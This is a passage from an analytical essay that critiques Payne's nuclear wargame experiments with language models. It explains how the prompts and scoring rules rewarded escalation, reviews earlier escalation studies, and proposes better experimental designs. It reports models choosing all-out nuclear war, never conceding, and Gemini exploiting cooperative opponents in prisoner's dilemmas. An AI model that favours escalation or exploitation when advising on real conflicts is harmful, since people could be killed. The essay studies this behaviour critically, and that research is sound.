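The stories in Payne's deadline games encouraged the models to use nuclear weapons. In First Strike, both sides read that an enemy attack is coming and that success "requires decisive nuclear action". In Regime Survival, they read about the nuclear taboo, but also that leaders facing national annihilation must consider every option. All three cases of all-out nuclear war occurred in these two stories. These cases show that the models would escalate to all-out nuclear war when a prompt strongly encouraged it, which is a weaker result than finding that they would do so without that encouragement.

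The scoring rules also rewarded escalation. In each turn, the side that took the more severe action gained territory, and it gained more when the difference in severity was larger. A side that got far enough ahead won immediately. Conceding to an aggressive rival would therefore have brought defeat closer. The models received verbal descriptions of their options without the underlying scores, but they could track the territorial balance from turn to turn.

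This makes one of Payne's most alarming findings much less surprising. No model ever chose any of the eight options that involved concession or withdrawal. The mildest action any model took was returning to the lines held before the crisis, which made up about 7% of choices. Payne suggests that the models may have learned in training to escalate but not to give in, or that they treated any concession as ruinous to their reputation. A simpler explanation is that conceding was a bad way to win this game.

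The rules also left out much of what deters nuclear war. The game ended in mutual destruction only if both sides chose all-out nuclear war on the same turn. A side that launched alone could win immediately by gaining enough territory, in which case its victim's second-strike capability had no effect. Nuclear threats made the other side back down only about a quarter of the time in Payne's games, but he did not test such threats where retaliation was assured.

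The models also could not look for a settlement that both sides preferred to fighting. One side's gain was always the other's loss, and in the resource story the winner took everything. The models could announce intentions but could not sign a treaty, share the prize or let the other side inspect their forces. The results are therefore evidence about brinkmanship, but provide little evidence about whether AI powers would find a deal within the bargaining range.

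Payne answers one likely objection, that the Cold War setting cued the models' behaviour. Each model played both sides, and models given the same setting acted very differently. Two copies of GPT-5.2 played for 40 turns without going beyond nuclear signalling, while two copies of Claude finished their game in seven turns. These differences are good evidence that the choice of model matters, but they don't show how much the models would all have escalated under rules that rewarded compromise.

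### Earlier tests and newer models

Payne cites two earlier experiments, both from 2024, that also found that models tended to escalate. Juan-Pablo Rivera and colleagues saw this in several models playing simplified conflicts. Max Lamparth and colleagues compared models with national security experts in a simulated crisis between the United States and China, and found the models significantly more aggressive. Newer models have since replaced those systems and the three that Payne tested, so none of these experiments tested the models a government would use today.

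Some habits may survive from one generation of models to the next. In 2025 Payne and Baptiste Alloui-Cros analysed nearly 32,000 decisions by earlier models in repeated prisoner's dilemmas. Google's Gemini exploited cooperative opponents, OpenAI's models kept cooperating even when this was disastrous for them, and Anthropic's Claude adapted to its opponents. Payne saw similar differences in the nuclear games. If such habits last, two AI powers might learn what to expect from each other's systems, although GPT-5.2's behaviour near a deadline shows how wrong those expectations could be.

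### Few runs and no real stakes

Even if the rules are unbiased, a few runs can miss an important outcome. If an exercise had a 50% chance of leading to war, all four of four runs would end without war about 6% of the time. An outcome with a 5% chance would not appear in any of 43 runs about 11% of the time. These figures assume the runs are independent. Games with the same facilitators and similar players provide less information than the same number of independent games, because one mistaken assumption can affect every run.

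Real stakes would probably change players' behaviour, but the direction is hard to predict. Someone playing a president doesn't have to fear for their family, which makes a reckless move easier. A player can also make a generous offer without worrying about voters, generals or a coup. The facilitators of Intelligence Rising saw both reckless attacks and unusually cautious pauses, and described the pauses as perhaps less realistic.

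AI models may not treat a simulation as a rehearsal for reality. Payne's resource story includes a "CRITICAL RULE" that whoever controls more territory after 15 turns wins everything. A model could reasonably conclude that it was playing a board game, in which using a nuclear weapon harms nobody. It might be more careful with real weapons, or fail to notice the difference after training on thousands of games. Payne suggests that models may also lack the fear that restrained Kennedy and Khrushchev in 1962. He adds that the nuclear taboo may be weaker among humans than it seems, because we have only about 80 years of experience with nuclear weapons and nobody has used them in a great-power crisis.

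Better experiments could separate some of these explanations. Researchers could run the same scenario with and without a deadline, then change the scoring so that war destroys part of the prize and both sides can gain from a settlement. They could also let the models sign agreements and inspect each other, and have human teams play under the same rules. If current models still escalated when a verified deal was clearly better for both sides, that would be much stronger evidence that AI advisers make war more likely.
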